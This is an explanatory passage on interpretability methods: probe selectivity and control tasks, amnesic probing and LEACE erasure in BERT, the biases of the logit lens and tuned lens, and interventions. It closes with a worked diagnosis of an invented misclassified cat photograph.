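All three probes look equally good on the real task. But the largest one also memorised random tags for most words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo's vectors represent parts of speech. This low selectivity isn't evidence that they don't, because it only leaves open whether the probe relied on something else (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

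Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe even if that layer represents grammar less well. Similarly, if cats in an image network's training photographs often lie on sofas, a probe on an early layer might predict "cat" because it detects a sofa.

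Control tasks don't transfer directly to photographs. They work for text because words recur, so a probe that has memorised a word's random tag can apply it in new sentences. Each photograph occurs only once, so any probe trained on randomly labelled photographs would score at chance on new ones. The control has to involve something that recurs, such as the background.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted control tasks in this way. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will lead to success. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better with the real labels, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC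 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

A researcher could shuffle the labels "cat" and "dog" among photographs with the same background. A probe that relies on the background, such as a sofa, would score about the same with shuffled labels as with real ones, while one that relies on the animal would do much better with real ones.

Researchers disagree about how much control tasks reveal. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on random tags, making it the least selective probe in the study by that standard, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The vectors from ELMo and similar models identify the word, which partly explains why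 probes succeed on random tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring the information needed to transmit both the probe and the labels it predicts, so that a probe that has to memorise a lot scores worse.

None of these measures shows whether the later layers use the information. A highly selective probe on layer 8 shows that "cat" is easy to extract there, but the rest of the network may not use it.

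### Erasing information from a layer

An erasure test removes the information and checks whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied one to BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. The test had four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the directions that the probe uses.
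3. Repeat with new probes until none does better than always giving the most common answer.
4. Let BERT predict words from the altered vectors, and compare its accuracy with the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

If $v$ is a direction of length 1, removing it changes the activations $h$ to

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\, v.$$

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the vector (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

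| Property | Probe accuracy | Always giving the most common answer | Word prediction, unaltered | Word prediction, property erased | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
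| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but BERT predicted words just as well after that information was erased. Erasing part of speech lowered its word-prediction accuracy by 32 points. Across all six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasure reduced word-prediction accuracy, although six properties are too few to rule out a link.

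Those erasures were at BERT's last layer, and information BERT doesn't use there may have mattered in earlier layers. In a version of the test where BERT couldn't see the word it had to predict, Elazar and colleagues erased phrase boundaries from one layer at a time. The damage was greatest in the middle layers, though still small. "Cat" might likewise remain decodable at a late layer as a leftover from earlier processing.

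The original erasure method can also remove far too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for three properties. Erasing a word's grammatical role in the sentence took 779 projections, although BERT's vectors have only 768 numbers. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 8.7%. The same number of random projections lowered it further, to 4.7%, so the drop was not evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles. The same was true of detailed part-of-speech tags.

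LEACE, a more precise method, needed only 41 projections to erase grammatical roles. Accuracy fell to 86.8%, while 41 random projections left it at 93.7%. So BERT seems to use grammatical roles, but erasing them lowers accuracy by about 7 points rather than 85. Mean projection, which removes the directions between the average vectors of the classes, lowered it by 15 points. Even the better methods therefore give estimates of how much the information matters that differ by a factor of two.

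### Misreadings by the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens involves no training, so it can't add knowledge from labelled examples. But it reads an early layer as if it were the last one, and a constant difference between the two can look like a change of prediction. Suppose later layers lower the score of "cat" by 2 points for every image. At layer 8, the lens gives a photograph 5 points for "cat" and 4 for "dog". If the later layers do nothing else, the final scores are 3 and 4. The prediction switches to "dog", although the later layers didn't respond to anything in the photograph.

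Belrose and colleagues also argue that a rational observer's beliefs shouldn't move in a direction one can predict in advance, so the shifts of a biased lens don't show a model updating on evidence. The bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B is 4 to 5 bits, while by the same measure the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits.

The tuned lens corrects much of this bias, and Belrose and colleagues tested whether it relies on the same information as the model. They searched for the direction whose erasure changed the lens's output most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They then erased each direction from the model itself. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that had a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

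That correlation concerns the size of the effects. To compare their direction, Belrose and colleagues replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with values from other inputs and checked whether the lens's output and the model's output shifted in the same way. In Pythia 160M, the two shifts matched less closely in earlier layers than in later ones. The early readings, which determine whether an error counts as a consistent early error, are therefore the least reliable.

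The choice of lens can change a study's conclusions. Belrose and colleagues measured prediction depth in Pythia 12B with both the tuned lens and the logit lens, and checked whether examples whose predictions settle in later layers are also the ones the model learned later in training. On QQP, a duplicate-question task, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. On RTE, the logit lens gave the higher correlation, 0.35 against 0.16. By contrast, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open language models can explain closed ones, found no sign of a significant effect on its results when it switched from the logit lens to the tuned lens, but this was an exploratory check with 100 prompts and one random seed.

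The tuned lens can learn to anticipate the final output, as one probably did in Deng's experiments. On a misclassified image, such a lens might give the final wrong class from the first layers onward, even if the middle layers favoured the true class. This would look like a consistent early error.

Gupta and colleagues checked for a different possible fault, that the tuned lens itself makes common words dominate the early layers. They trained a lens with 1,000 times fewer updates for the most common token, and that token was still very often the top prediction in early layers. This makes it unlikely that the lens caused the pattern, but it doesn't test whether the lens anticipates the final output.

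### How the analyst's choices change the type of error

The next table gives invented readings for the photograph of the cat. The network is a twelve-block vision transformer, and its final output is "dog". An error counts as late-switch if the reading after block 10 is "cat".

| Readout | Block 2 | Block 4 | Block 6 | Block 8 | Block 10 | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | rabbit | fox | cat | cat | cat | Overthinking, late-switch |
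| Linear probe trained on fewer images | rabbit | bear | fox | cat | dog | Overthinking, true class read once |
| Logit lens | rug | rug | fox | dog | dog | Never-correct |
| Tuned lens | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | Never-correct, consistent early |

The network, the photograph and the output are the same in every row. Other choices can also change the type of error. If the researcher places linear probes only after blocks 2 and 4, the error becomes never-correct. If the researcher accepts a class only after two matching readings in a row, the probe trained on fewer images no longer finds the true class either.

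Results in real studies also depend on how strict the criterion is. A stricter readout halved the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's errors for which an earlier layer's reading was correct, and a stricter stability rule moved the average decision layer of the ImageNet ResNets deeper.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much defensible choices can change which part of a network an explanation identifies. The study exam circuit discovery, a group of methods that search for the connections responsible for a behaviour, and doesn't use intermediate predictions. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name.

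Mahale took every setting from published code and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 yielded a circuit. The circuit was mainly in the early layers in 47.9% of these cases, the late layers in 43.6% and the middle layers in 8.5%. Two competent analysts studying the same behaviour with the same software could therefore attribute it to opposite ends of the network.

Much of this disagreement comes from the size of the circuits. In Mahale's counts, 84% of the circuits with the most components were mainly in the early layers, while 74% of those with the fewest were mainly in the late layers. Among circuits with the same number of connections, 27% of pairs of analyses still located the behaviour in different parts of the network. The figure was 38% for random circuits of the same size, so the discovered circuits contain some information about where the behaviour arises.

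These figures come from one model and one task, and they can't be applied to lens readings. But a researcher who attributes a misclassification to the late layers has made similar choices of readout, layers and stability rule. Repeating the analysis with a few alternatives shows how much the conclusion depends on those choices.

### What interventions add

An intervention changes activations during the forward pass. Measuring its effect on the output can test whether the network uses the information that a readout decoded.

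The simplest intervention removes a component. In a transformer, each block adds updates to a running vector, and a researcher can leave out the update from block 11 or replace it with its average over many images. If the output changes from "dog" to "cat", the error depended on what block 11 added. Removing attention heads from GPT-J was a test of this kind. In a plain convolutional network such as VGG-16, leaving out a whole layer is often impossible because the next layer has no other input.

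If the output stays the same, later layers may have compensated. Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT and trained new probes on the layers after it. These probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual when the erasure was in one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points less accurate when it was in a later layer. Later layers evidently rebuilt much of the information erased early on, perhaps from traces that linear erasure leaves behind.

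Compensation is hard to predict. When the word in question was hidden from BERT, probes of later layers were only 33% to 42% accurate after erasure at the second layer, close to the 32% from always guessing the most common tag. If an intervention has no effect, it therefore makes sense to probe the later layers for the erased information, or to erase it at every later layer too.

A second kind of intervention replaces activations with those from another input. This avoids unnatural values such as zeros, but the replacement has to be partial. If a researcher copies all of layer 8 from a correctly classified cat into the run for a misclassified one, a feedforward network will output "cat" whatever caused the error, because the layers above receive no other input. Copying one token's vector, one block's update or one direction is more informative.

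Gupta and colleagues copied a single vector, the one at the answer position in a film-review prompt, into the same layer while Pythia-6.9B was answering a multiple-choice question. When they replaced the vector in the early layers, the model still answered A, B, C or D, but when they replaced it in the later layers, the model answered "positive" or "negative". The content of this vector in the early layers therefore hardly constrains the answer, because later computation overwrites it. If a lens decodes the right answer from such an early vector but the model's final answer is wrong, the later layers may never have relied on the decoded answer.

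A third kind erases the class direction, for example the direction that separates cats from dogs. On the misclassified photograph, the researcher has to look at the margin, which is the score of "cat" minus the score of "dog". Erasing evidence for "cat" should leave the output at "dog" whether or not the later layers used that evidence. If the margin falls from −0.4 to −1.9, the later layers were using the evidence, but it was too weak to make the output "cat". If the margin stays at −0.4, they either didn't use the evidence or restored it. Erasing random directions shows how much the margin changes from erasure alone.

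### Readings that several methods confirm

An intermediate prediction is evidence about the network's computation when several readouts produce it and an intervention confirms it. The best reply to the objections above is that some results meet this standard, at least in part.

*Overthinking the Truth* used the logit lens and found that wrong examples in the prompt mislead only the later layers. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models. With wrong examples, calibrated accuracy peaked at about 40% to 45% in an early layer of each model and fell to chance by the output. The pattern therefore isn't specific to the logit lens, and removing attention heads from GPT-J shows that specific late components help cause it. This evidence is weaker because the head removal and the tuned lens experiment used different models.

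Gupta and colleagues come closer, because they used a lens and an intervention on the same models. In the tuned lens's predictions, the allowed answers reached the top of the ranking near the layer where the copied film-review vector began to determine the answer. The intervention didn't involve the lens, so this agreement is good evidence that the lens had found a real change in the computation. However, the evidence concerns the set of allowed answers and doesn't show that the lens identifies the right answer among them.

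Another argument relies on how the tuned lens is trained. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave language models sequences from an artificial random process, for which the best possible prediction is known exactly. The lens's predictions from the early-to-middle layers were closer to that best prediction than the model's final output was. The lens was trained only on the model's outputs. According to this argument, it therefore couldn't have added the right answer itself, and the later layers must have moved away from that answer.

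This is a stronger result than a correct reading from a probe trained on true labels, but it isn't quite a guarantee. If the model's outputs scatter around the best prediction, a simple lens fitted to many of them may average out the scatter and become more accurate than the outputs themselves. An intervention that carries the middle-layer information to the output would help rule this out. Chen and colleagues did something similar for code prediction when they reused earlier activations.

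Even a confirmed reading shows only that the activations at layer 8 contained evidence for "cat" and that later layers responded to it, not that the network held a belief. An ordinary forward pass doesn't commit the network to a class before the final output, so "changed its mind" also wrongly suggests that it had already reached a decision.

### A diagnosis of one misclassified photograph

The tests can be combined on the photograph of the cat, which wears a collar in this example. The network is the twelve-block vision transformer from the previous table, with frozen weights, and all results are invented. The final margin of "cat" over "dog" is −0.4. Every intervention on the vectors changes the class token's vector, which is the input to the final classifier.

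| Test | Result | What the researcher may now claim |
|---|---|---|
| Five people label the photograph without seeing the original label | All write "cat" and see no other animal | The output "dog" is an error |
| Linear probes read the class | "Cat" after blocks 6, 8 and 10 | A linear readout can extract "cat" from these blocks |
| The same probes read dog photographs that the network gets right | "Cat" for 3% of them after block 10 | The probe doesn't simply favour "cat" for any similar animal |
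| Logit lens, corrected for the average update of later blocks | "Dog" after block 8, "cat" after block 10 | Two readouts agree on "cat", but only after block 10 |
| Erase the direction between cats and dogs after block 10 | Margin falls to −1.9, while random directions change it by at most 0.1 | Blocks 11 and 12 use this evidence for "cat", but other evidence outweighs it |
| Replace each update in blocks 11 and 12 with its average, one at a time | Only replacing the MLP update in block 11 changes the output, with a margin of +0.8 for "cat" | The error depends on what this MLP adds |
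| Edit the photograph so that fur covers the collar | The output becomes "cat" | The collar, or the edit itself, affects the error |
| Copy the block 11 MLP update from the edited photograph into the original run | The output becomes "cat" | The effect of the edit passes through this MLP |

Before the erasure test, the researcher can call this a late-switch error under two readouts, but can't say that the network used the evidence for "cat". The corrected logit lens also narrows the claim. The probe's readings after blocks 6 and 8 may reflect information in a form that the final classifier can't read, or information that only the probe uses. Erasing the direction after those blocks would help distinguish between these explanations.

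To interpret the result for the MLP, the researcher needs to compare it with results for other photographs. Suppose the researcher replaces the same update in 200 photographs of dogs that the network classifies correctly, and the output changes to "cat" for 120 of them. The MLP is then part of how the network normally recognises dogs, and the error in this case was that it responded to a cat. If the output changes for only 5 of the 200, the MLP's contribution is more specific to photographs like the misclassified one.

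Testing the collar's effect requires two comparisons. The first is to cover an equally large patch of the cat's back. If the output no longer stays at "dog", the edit itself may be responsible. The second is to add the same collar to 100 correctly classified cats to see whether the effect is general. If the network then classifies 40 of them as "dog", but only 2 when a plain strip of cloth replaces the collar, the researcher may claim that this network treats collars as evidence for dogs. If the collar changes none of the classifications, the claim holds only for the original photograph.

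If the margin had stayed at −0.4 in the erasure test, the researcher would have had to probe the class token after blocks 11 and 12 for the erased information. If "cat" could be decoded there again, that would mean the blocks had compensated, perhaps by drawing on the image patches, and the researcher would have to erase the direction from the patches too. If "cat" was still missing, that would mean the correct prediction after block 10 had no detectable effect on the output. The MLP in block 11 could still have contributed to the error, but the researcher could no longer say that it had overridden a correct prediction.
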